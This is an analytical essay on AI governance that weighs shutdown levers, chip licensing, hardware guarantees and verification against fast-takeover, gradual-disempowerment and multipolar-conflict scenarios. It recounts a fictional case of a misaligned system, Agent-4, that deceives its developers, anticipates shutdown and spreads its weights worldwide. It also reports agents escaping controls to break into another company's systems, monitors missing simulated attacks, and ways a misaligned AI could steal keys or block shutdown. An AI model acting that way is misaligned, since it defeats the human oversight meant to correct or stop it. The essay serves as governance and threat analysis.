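# Conflicts between the coordination capabilities that different AI catastrophe scenarios call for

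## Three AI catastrophe scenarios and what each asks of states

In AI governance, a coordination capability is something states can do together, or to each other by agreement, because they built the equipment, institutions or rules beforehand. Examples include an agreed power to shut down AI computing in several countries, secure channels for emergencies, inspection of data centres and registers of where AI chips go. Researchers propose such capabilities to protect against an AI catastrophe, but they do not all have the same catastrophe in mind. A capability that helps against one may do nothing about another and may make a third worse.

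Three scenarios recur in the literature. In a fast takeover, a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals people did not intend) gains decisive power within days to months. In a gradual loss of control, people lose influence over years as AI systems take over economic, political and military functions, with no single moment of crisis. In a multipolar AI conflict, competition over AI leads rival states or AI systems to harm each other or go to war. The evidence for all three consists mostly of arguments and detailed stories. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step of such a story does not support the rest.

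### Fast takeover

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, places Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* among the conventional accounts, in which AI systems seize control rapidly. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes the stock version, in which a hostile system surprises its makers and soon gains an advantage nobody can overcome, but doubts that events will follow it. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from a forecasting group, gives a dated example. In September 2027, an American company has a system, Agent-4, that outperforms the best human experts at hacking and AI research and secretly works against its developers. Because it expects to be caught, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone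 who has them to run it. Researchers circulate their evidence of misalignment at the end of September, and a whistleblower leaks it on 10 October. After a week of official testing, the US president orders every running copy shut down late that month. China freezes its copy too, but Agent-4 has already sent its weights to crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world, and it publishes them in November.

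The order fails for three reasons, which suggest what states would need. It comes about a month after the researchers' memo, so states would need to act faster. It reaches only the computers under one government, so states would need to be able to stop a misaligned system everywhere a copy could run. Agent-4 also foresees the order and has time to prepare, so states would need surprise, because a system can do less in advance if it knows less about how and when people would stop it.

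### Gradual loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well because they need people. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, economies and states will no longer need people, and much of the pressure to keep them content will disappear. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which relies on oil or similar revenue and is less accountable to its citizens. This could happen without any AI system plotting it, because firms and ministries follow their own incentives, and those that hold back from using AI lose ground to those that do not.

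In *TASRA*, a classification of society-wide AI risks, Critch and Russell (2023) tell a story of how this could happen. Companies buy software to assist managers, who find it can do nearly all of their jobs. Competition then pushes almost every firm to automate fully or close. Goods get cheaper, severance pay is generous, and life improves in almost every country. Meanwhile, automated firms in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that can run without anything from outside. Auditors learn little because the firms leave no paper trail that a person can follow. By the time farmland and drinking water begin to run short, people depend on the web for their basic needs. In the best ending, they shut it down anyway, causing decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

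The power to stop AI quickly is of little use in this scenario, because by the time anyone wants to use it, stopping would be ruinous. A record of AI's role in the economy and government would help more, if it begins early. It has to cover many years, because a slow drift is visible only by comparison with earlier years. Growth figures could look excellent throughout, and Christiano thinks there may never be a point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. The record also has to be public, because governments and large firms may themselves be slipping out of human control and should not be the only ones holding the evidence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, their unsupervised spending, and their role in courts and security services. These figures have to be comparable between countries,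 because if one country gives up some of AI's economic benefits to keep its people in charge and others do not, the most powerful economies end up being those where people have the least say.

### Multipolar AI conflict

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict, among parties whose interests partly clash and partly coincide, as any outcome to which there was an alternative better for at least one party and worse for none. This includes war and races in which every side cuts corners on safety. AI systems that are faithful to their owners can still fight if those owners are opposed. Military use is the most obvious concern. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models ran eight simulated states. All five models showed some form of escalation, even when peaceful options were available. The experiment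 dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about how current models behave, but it shows that escalation can arise from a neutral starting position without anyone instructing a model to be aggressive.

The Agent-4 story becomes this second kind of catastrophe. Chinese leaders, advised by an AI system secretly allied with Agent-4, conclude that Washington shut Agent-4 down because it would not serve American dominance. More than a dozen other countries, afraid that the United States will leave them behind, start running Agent-4 themselves. On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Iran calls the strike a defensive move to slow the American programme. Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the programme continues. Washington retaliates against Iran but goes no further, and the powers sign a treaty that initially requires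 switching off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind the scenario, says the sequence feels too fast and too optimistic, though similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

Hammond and colleagues name uncertainty about what the other side will do and the inability to promise peace credibly as two widely recognised causes of costly conflict. To reduce the uncertainty, states need reassurance in the form of evidence that a rival is not about to win outright. To make promises credible, they need forms of restraint that others can rely on. They also need limits on coercion, because a state that can cripple another's AI industry at will cannot easily persuade anyone that it never would. In the story, the American shutdown order was too slow to contain the system, but it alarmed other governments enough to turn them against Washington.

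### Compute, chips and verification

Most of the proposed capabilities work through compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Training sets a model's weights by passing enormous amounts of data through it, and inference is running the finished model. Both rely mostly on specialised chips. Computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Leading developers use many thousands of these chips, housed in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy power supply and cooling. Chips attract regulators because they are expensive, come from a concentrated supply chain, and are easier to count than ideas.

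A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which someone must declare an activity, submit it to monitoring, or stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of thresholds. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to frontier AI development. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

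An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If sixteen of them each achieve half that rate in practice, the cluster reaches 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years; coarser number formats would roughly halve those times. A hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore cross the lower threshold but could not easily cross the upper one unless its owner pooled many such clusters. Better algorithms are the larger weakness because they get more capability from the same number of operations, so the draft agreement restricts some research as well as chips.

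Verification means gathering evidence that a party is keeping an agreement. In the draft, governments would first find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would track new chips from the factory, then check whether the chips in each facility are training new models or only running old ones. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of it. Verification doesn't stop a state that breaks the agreement openly, so Scher and colleagues propose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupting that state's project.

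### Capabilities against scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four government strategies against four risks. It gives an internationally coordinated halt a low risk of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war, and a medium risk of locking in a bad political order. It gives a world in which states hold each other back by threatening sabotage a medium risk of loss of control and a high risk of war. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour the halt. The paper does not rate gradual loss of control separately, and each strategy combines many tools, so a reader cannot tell which tool creates the risk.

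The table below instead considers capabilities one at a time. Its entries are hypotheses about each capability in its basic form, before any redesign to reduce its harms.

| Capability | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar AI conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint shutdown: an agreed power to stop AI in more than one country | Helps: reaches copies abroad | Neutral: comes after dependence has set in | Harms: one side may turn it on another |
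| Discretionary enforcement: the holder can disable particular chips at will | Helps: acts at once | Harms: concentrates power in the holder | Harms: a ready means of coercion |
| Ruleset enforcement: the same published rules bind all covered chips | Neutral: blocks only what the rules foresaw | Helps: people can read and contest the rules | Helps: hard to single out a rival |
| Sabotage deterrence: each state can disable a rival's AI project | Helps: slows the race | Neutral | Harms: an attack may escalate |
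| Strong security for weights and data centres | Helps: makes theft and escape harder | Neutral | Harms: a rival loses its means of stopping the project |
| Confidential emergency channels | Helps: allows action without warning | Harms: keeps decisions off the public record | Helps: leaders can correct misreadings |
| Open records of AI use and monitoring | Harms: reveals what the monitors look for | Helps: makes drift visible | Helps: eases fear of hidden programmes |
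| Inspection of data centres | Helps: finds forbidden training | Neutral: sees chips, not social dependence | Neutral: reassures rivals but exposes secrets |
| Chip tracking | Helps: finds hardware a copy could use | Harms: may grow into wider surveillance | Helps: uncovers secret build-ups |

No row of the table has "helps" in every column. Scher and colleagues would object to the first row, since they expect a halt to reduce geopolitical instability and mass unemployment as well as the risk of takeover. Much of the disagreement is about timing. A halt may well calm the rivalry between major powers once they have all accepted it, but the table covers the power to impose a halt, which exists before anyone agrees to use it and may frighten those it could be used against.

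### How the capabilities conflict

The harms in the table arise in different ways, which call for different remedies. Sometimes a tool can also be put to hostile use. A mechanism for switching off an escaped AI system would also let its holder switch off a rival's data centres during a trade dispute. Changing the tool's design may be enough to prevent this. Sometimes one scenario requires a practice that another rules out. Emergency planners want to hide their detection methods from AI systems that can read anything public, while people watching for slow drift want those methods published. Engineering can't remove this conflict, but states may be able to divide the information by audience or release date. And sometimes building a tool changes rivals' incentives before anyone uses it. A state that starts hardening its data centres may give a rival reason to attack before the work is done,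 so the order of construction, and what the state tells others about it, can matter as much as the tool.

A state could avoid these conflicts if it knew which catastrophe to expect, but it does not, and the scenarios can also occur together or lead to one another. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that a single race to superintelligence brings on mass unemployment, world war and uncontrollable AI together. Christiano expects societies to drift slowly into dependence on automated systems, and then some shock, perhaps a war between states, to set off a cascade of failures from which people cannot recover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as small disruptions that wear down resilience until one event triggers the catastrophe.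 *Why do we need social singularity?* observes that the gradual accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress. A war or a takeover attempt would interrupt it.

Some proposals therefore try to meet several needs at once. In *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan rests on a "verified slowdown" in which companies open up "everything but the model weights" to outside scrutiny. The weights stay secret because anyone who stole them could run the system. How much else companies can safely make public depends on who would read it, and the readers would include rival states and the AI systems under scrutiny.

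## How a joint shutdown works and how it can become a weapon

Governments would have to combine several measures to carry out a joint shutdown, rather than rely on a single switch, because a powerful AI system runs on many computers at once and its copies may be in several countries. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what a halt would need and grades each tool by how close it is to working. The paper and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

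### The shutdown levers

Cutting the electricity is the bluntest way to shut down a data centre. The operator disconnects the building from the grid and from its backup supply on its government's orders, and every chip inside stops. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that other countries can check this from outside by watching the site's power draw or its heat. Any hospital or banking systems that share the building stop too, so Scher and colleagues want states to keep AI chips apart from other computers. They allow 120 days for moving large clusters into monitored facilities. Cutting the power takes minutes once someone has given the order, but the order may take much longer. If one state suspects a hidden site in another, the agreement's governing council must first approve an inspection, and the host then has 24 hours to grant access.

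Cutting power to known buildings does not stop copies of an AI system running elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly easy to stop an AI system confined to data centres. But if copies have spread to personal computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), finding them all may be impossible. The last resorts they suggest studying include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons, and releasing pervasive cyberweapons. They do not know whether any of these would work, and all of them would hurt people who have nothing to do with the AI system.

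If chips need a licence to run, withholding it can stop them even when nobody knows where they are. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each new AI chip. Each block performs a simple but essential operation and stores an allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with every operation. To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns the result as a licence. The block checks the signature before topping up the allowance. Because the random number is new each time, an old licence can't be reused. Ten thousand of these blocks would fill about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. Anyone trying to unlock the chip would have to defeat most of them without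 damaging the circuits beside them.

The authoriser stops the chip by not replying. Petrie chose this arrangement because an "off" command may never reach an offline, shielded chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a milder version from the research institute RAND, in which an unlicensed chip keeps running at 1% of its normal performance.

Refusing a licence is a slow way to stop chips. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that engineers have time to repair a broken connection. If every chip holds at least three days of allowance, a shorter network failure does no harm, but a refusal to renew also takes at least three days to stop any chip. A smaller allowance would stop chips sooner but leave less time for repairs. Licensing also doesn't affect chips that have already shipped without it. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of restrictions built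 into hardware as "low", their grade for tools without working prototypes, and that of controls applied by the data centre as "high". Scher and colleagues, drawing on an earlier estimate, expect strong on-chip mechanisms to take two to five years to develop.

With remote disabling, by contrast, a chip runs by default until someone sends it a command to stop. The draft agreement would let the council disable chips this way when it cannot verify how their owners use them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes clusters that shut down, remotely or automatically, when they exceed a compute threshold. A command could stop connected chips almost at once, but it would not reach chips that their owners had taken offline, and an AI system in control of the surrounding network might block it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*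 identifies the main obstacle as political, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them.

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can close an account in minutes but need to know who their customers are to close the right one. Cloud companies already commonly check identities, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, called for such checks on foreign customers. For finer control, MuleSoft, a division of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs. It can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. These controls don't affect a customer with its own hardware. An escaped system might also rent computers under a false name, so Barnett and colleagues suggest strict checks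 at online financial services and job platforms as well as at cloud companies.

A developer can also stop running its own model. OpenAI tightened its procedure for this after its agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios, an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI believes its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But when Anthropic tested its monitoring of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed the same 20 in all ten trials and reliably caught only eight. Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove copies outside the developer's servers, whether stolen or supplied to customers.

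These levers amount to a joint shutdown only if more than one state controls them. In the draft agreement, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, decides by consensus. A technical body under it can pause a training run that shows worrying behaviour, but either council member can veto that body's decisions. The United States and China could therefore each block a joint order against their own projects, which is a serious gap if the dangerous system belongs to one of them. Other countries would have no veto. To cover the gap, the draft allows "Protective Actions", in which any member with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules may act alone, by sabotage, seizure or military force.

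### How the levers serve a rival

A state that holds the licence keys for chips a rival depends on could begin by renewing its allies' licences on time and the rival's a little late, blaming security reviews. The draft agreement openly favours its members. They may not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members without authorisation, which the draft presumes will be refused, and its commentary suggests that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models remotely. Scher and colleagues regard access to chips as a reward for joining, but a government that stays out may see the rule as two great powers deciding whether it can have AI.

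The keyholder can also win concessions by threatening to withhold licences, without actually refusing any. During a trade dispute, for example, its negotiators might mention that next month's licences are under review. The threat is credible because carrying it out would kill nobody directly and the keyholder could reverse it the next day. The threat also grows stronger as the other state's economy and army come to rely more on the chips.

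If war looks likely, the keyholder has a reason to go further and shut down the AI systems its rival uses for intelligence analysis, supply planning and cyber defence. The advantage would be greatest in the first hours, before the rival could switch to other systems. The rival's generals know this, so in a crisis they have a reason to attack while their own systems still work. The ability to shut down a rival's systems can therefore make both sides quicker to fight, even if neither wants a war.

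An attacker could use the rules on Protective Actions as an excuse. The draft presumes that anyone developing AI without authorisation and beyond the agreed limits aims to build superintelligence, so an attacker would need to prove only the breach. Other members promise not to retaliate against measured actions. Scher and colleagues include safeguards. A state must treat force as a last resort, keep it proportionate, and publish its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not use the agreement as a pretext for regime change or seizing territory. But the council reviews an attack only after it happens, and if the attacker is the United States or China, that state sits on the council and could apparently block a finding against itself.

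Thieves could also use the levers, with effects that depend on the design. Stolen credentials for remote disabling would let a thief switch chips off, whereas a stolen licence key would let a thief keep chips running for ever, because the key signs permissions. A misaligned AI system that obtained the key could therefore defeat the lever in the emergency it was built for. To turn licensed chips off, an attacker would have to cut the network or destroy every copy of the key, and Petrie warns that destroying every copy would disable the chips permanently. Keeping many backups reduces that danger but makes the key easier to steal. Petrie's main remedy for theft is to require several independent parties to approve each use of the key.

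A shutdown mechanism can also cause a conflict when nobody has used it. If a cable breaks or a licensing server fails during a military standoff and chips in one country start to shut down, its leaders can't easily tell a fault from a deliberate shutdown. The draft agreement gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but even five is a long wait for a country whose air defences depend on the chips. Leaders can also misread a real emergency. In the AI Futures Project's story, Chinese leaders mistake the shutdown of Agent-4 for a bid for American dominance.

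### The always/never problem

Nuclear planners have faced a similar difficulty for decades. A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate leader orders its use and must never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Many measures that serve one aim weaken the other. From the 1960s the United States fitted warheads with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming the weapon without a code. The lock stops a thief or a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal officer if an attack has killed everyone who could send the code. Giving officers the code in advance solves that problem, but a rogue officer could then arm the weapon.

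For a shutdown lever, "always" means that it stops a dangerous AI system whenever the proper authority orders it to, and "never" means that nobody stops AI by accident or for any other purpose. How much weight each deserves depends on which mistake would be worse. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *T* the cost of ignoring a genuine alarm, and *F* the cost of shutting down on a false one. Shutting down has the lower expected cost when

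*q* × *T* > (1 − *q*) × *F*, or equivalently *q* > *F* / (*F* + *T*).

Someone who fears a fast takeover might think *T* is a hundred times larger than *F*, and so should shut down when an alarm has about a 1% chance of being genuine. Someone who thinks a mistaken shutdown could start a nuclear war might judge the two costs equal and wait until the chance passes 50%. Both reason correctly from their own estimates. Under the 1% rule, however, alarms that barely qualify will be false about 99 times in 100, and a government may mistake any of the resulting shutdowns for an attack.

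The same disagreement runs through the details of the design:

| Design choice | Fast takeover favours | Rivalry favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | One or two people, chosen beforehand | Several states, including the one affected |
| If nobody responds to an alarm | Shut down | Keep running |
| Length of a licence | Hours | Weeks |
| Warning | None, since the AI system may read it | Notice, with reasons |
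| Restarting | Only after a full investigation | Quickly, if the evidence does not hold up |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule guards against a takeover, because staff must pause the activity unless they can show that the alarm is false. That is sensible inside one company, where a needless pause means some lost work. The draft agreement is less consistent. Its council does nothing without consensus, which protects against misuse. But owners must switch off any chips whose use the technical body cannot verify well enough, which protects against a hidden danger. A member that distrusts the whole process may also act alone.

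### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips

In 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over a suspected foreign off-switch in the H20, a weaker AI chip that the company made for Chinese data centres to comply with US export controls. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that the regulator cited unnamed American security experts, who had supposedly said that someone could track the chips and disable them remotely. The regulator published no evidence. The suspicion had some context, because members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. The bill would require location tracking on export-controlled chips and could let the commerce secretary approve further mechanisms for any foreign policy purpose.

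Nvidia replied with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement denying that its chips contain such controls and arguing that they never should. The company objects that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure that hackers would eventually find, and that nobody should be able to disable hardware without its owner's knowledge and consent. It also lists what its processors run, including hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in this position because its H20 chip brought in billions of dollars a quarter. Much of the statement also seems to address lawmakers in Washington, who were considering new requirements, more than regulators in Beijing.

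NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed in 1993 with built-in government access, as proof that adversaries exploit such access. The flaw that CPO Magazine describes instead let users keep the encryption and lock the government out. In always/never terms, this was an "always" failure, because the control didn't work when its owner wanted it to. A better example of hostile capture is Dual EC, a component that the security company RSA put in some products under a $10 million deal with the NSA. In 2015, investigators found signs that hackers, possibly backed by China, had turned Dual EC in firewall products into their own spying tool.

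The H20 dispute suggests that a state may treat the mere possibility of an off-switch as a security threat, though it gives no reason to think that the chips had one. Nvidia's argument is strongest against secret switches that one party controls, and Petrie's published design would avoid some of it. Thousands of separate blocks on each chip are hard to defeat all at once, but the authoriser's key remains a single point of failure unless several parties share it. Nobody asked China whether it would accept a switch that it knew about and helped to control.

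### SWIFT and weaponized interdependence

Banking offers a clearer case of a shared system becoming a means of coercion. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries the payment instructions that banks around the world send each other. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) uses it as a main example and argues that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where everybody else already is. A state with legal power over a hub can then watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

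SWIFT's members built it to make payments efficient, and it long presented itself as neutral. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained its data to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, under pressure from the United States and a new European Union regulation, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. It reconnected many of them in 2016, after the nuclear agreement with Iran. When the United States abandoned that agreement in 2018, SWIFT suspended some of them again, although European governments wanted the agreement to survive.

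Chip licensing would create a similar dependence. A licensed chip needs somebody's continuing approval, as a bank needs its connection to SWIFT, whereas the maker of an unlicensed chip loses control of it on delivery. SWIFT's history also suggests that a neutral operator may not stay neutral once a powerful state pressures it, and the events of 2018 show that objections from other important members do not always protect the target.

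The SWIFT case does not show how much damage a chip shutdown would do. Iran faced an oil embargo and other financial sanctions at the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of losing the network. A bank that loses SWIFT can also still send messages by slower routes, while a stopped chip does nothing. The 2012 decision had broad support in Europe and America, so it is weak evidence that one state could seize a truly joint system alone. Cutting others off can also hurt the state that does it, since Russia and China have built their own payment-messaging systems.

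### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can fear this kind of leverage even when the supplier is one of their own companies. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, barred the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic refused. In March Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

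The Pentagon's case rested partly on a fear that Anthropic might suddenly shut Claude down. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Emil Michael, a senior official, wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. In its opening brief on appeal, the company said that it loses access to Claude once the military deploys it (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). The California court agreed that Anthropic has no such access. The limits on use were purely contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model. In August the court ruled for Anthropic, finding that officials had punished it for criticising the government.

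The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on a separate designation under a different law. On 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the reasoning at length. The majority read the law to cover anyone who can manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. In response to the point that Claude has no kill switch, the judges said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". A model that is no longer updated is safe from its maker's influence, but it soon loses its value.

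Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, which does not include a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, agrees, and its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that officials could use the law to coerce suppliers. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues instead that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

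The ruling shows that a government can persuade judges to treat influence over an AI system as a security risk even when there is no off-switch or hostile intent. If the Pentagon will not accept that influence from an American company, neither the US nor the Chinese military seems likely to rely on chips that need the other government's signature. The Pentagon called Claude a significant risk but still allowed itself up to 180 days to remove it, which suggests how disruptive a sudden loss might be.

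The case is limited evidence because nobody shut Claude down, and the appeals judges, who deferred considerably to the military, were deciding what a procurement law covers. The California court's findings also raise the possibility that the talk of risk was partly a pretext. If so, the clearest coercion came from the government, which threatened both to ban Anthropic's product and to force the company to supply it.

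### Whether the danger of coercion is worth accepting

Supporters of a halt can accept most of this and still want the means to carry one out. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, end the United States' lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and open some routes to authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and that governments act against far smaller risks in the nuclear industry. They also expect the race to concentrate power, since one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. A state that stopped alone would gain little. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

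Timing strengthens their argument. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, governments can focus on controlling large training runs. Afterwards, they must also control how people run existing models, which Barnett and colleagues expect to require much more intrusive measures, if it is possible at all. Waiting for controls that no state could abuse may therefore lead to harsher ones later. States can also already coerce each other with export controls, so a fair comparison counts only the coercion that new controls would add.

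In principle, the extra danger could be worth accepting even if it exceeded the benefit in percentage points. Suppose a lever cuts the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point and raises the chance of a major war by three. It is still worthwhile if a takeover would be more than three times as bad as the war, and anyone who expects a takeover to end in extinction may well think so. But nobody has reliable figures for either change, and the benefit depends on where the AI system is running. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a shutdown works best while the system remains in known data centres and may fail once copies have escaped.

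Coercion also directly reduces the benefit of a joint shutdown. A state that fears its supplier will look for chips the supplier can't switch off, and China already had alternatives from Huawei when the H20 dispute began. In a real emergency, a shutdown couldn't switch off the chips that state had bought or made outside the system. If fear of the shutdown drives enough chips out of the system, the shutdown will fail against a fast takeover as well as making conflict more likely. A state would have less reason to leave if nobody could use the shutdown against it without meeting conditions it had agreed to in advance.

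## Shutdown designs that are hard to aim at one rival

States could build such conditions into the chips. The most detailed design for this is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned a series of reports on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the device, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how rival states could share control of it.

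### A processor that checks the rules

Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a smaller chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can sign records of what the chip has done and block operations that break any rules in its software. To enforce a limit on training compute, for example, each processor counts the operations behind every intermediate result and sends the count along with the result to the next chip. The processors block any step that would push the total over the limit.

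If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the device's secret keys and may also blow microscopic fuses, ruining the AI chip. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely and use it as an off-switch.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places flexHEGs among the mechanisms that still lack working prototypes. A flexHEG with a lone guarantee processor has a single point of failure, whereas an attacker would have to defeat thousands of security blocks in Petrie's design. Nobody has published how much sending all of an AI chip's traffic through the guarantee processor would slow the chip.

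### Discretionary and ruleset enforcement

Aarne and Petrie distinguish discretionary enforcement, which lets its holder act against particular chips, from ruleset enforcement, which binds all covered chips alike. A licence that a government issues chip by chip is discretionary. So is the scheme of Al Ramiah and colleagues, in which each chip has a fixed budget of operations and a central authority grants or refuses more according to current risk, legal status and compliance with safety protocols. These grounds are so broad that the authority could usually find a reason to refuse a rival. Some discretionary controls are harder to aim at one rival. For instance, chips might run only if they are close enough to an approved server. If the signals they send it are anonymous, the server's owner can shut down a whole region but can't single out one company in it.

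A ruleset might instead forbid every chip to help train a model above a certain size until the model has passed a safety test. A government that wanted to use this rule against a rival would have to obey it too. The rule needs no decision in a crisis, but it blocks only what its writers foresaw, so it would not stop a misaligned system already trained and running within the rules. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that a chip can recognise malicious use, since the same computation finds a software flaw whether the user means to repair it or exploit it. In an unforeseen emergency, states would have to change the rules on every chip at short notice, perhaps by banning all large workloads, so control over those changes matters more than the original rules.

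Rules that are worded the same for every state can still affect states unequally. A coalition with enough votes could slow down the type of chip or model that one state relies on most. Aarne and Petrie see no clear mechanism that would guarantee neutral rules.

### Who can change the rules

In the basic arrangement, a few approvers, probably major states or blocs, each hold a secret signing key. The factory builds the matching public keys into every guarantee processor, which accepts new rules only if all the approvers have signed them. Smaller states might share an approver. Each approver can block a rule aimed at it, which is the main protection against abuse. It can also block a rule that everyone else thinks is urgent, so the approver least worried about AI decides how strict the rules are.

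Each update expires after a set time, perhaps three months, and a chip locks if its owner has not installed a newer one. Without expiry dates, owners could avoid a stricter rule by never updating. But expiry also means that any approver could eventually lock every covered chip in the world by refusing to sign new updates. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the device on its own chips could do this with little harm to itself.

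Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the current rules. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to a strict new rule while secretly extending the old one for some of its own data centres. If an extension took two approvers out of three, any two could refuse together and make demands of the third. One possible remedy for secret extensions is to keep each approver's key inside a tamper-resistant device that numbers every signature, so that an approver can't sign two conflicting updates, but the details still need research.

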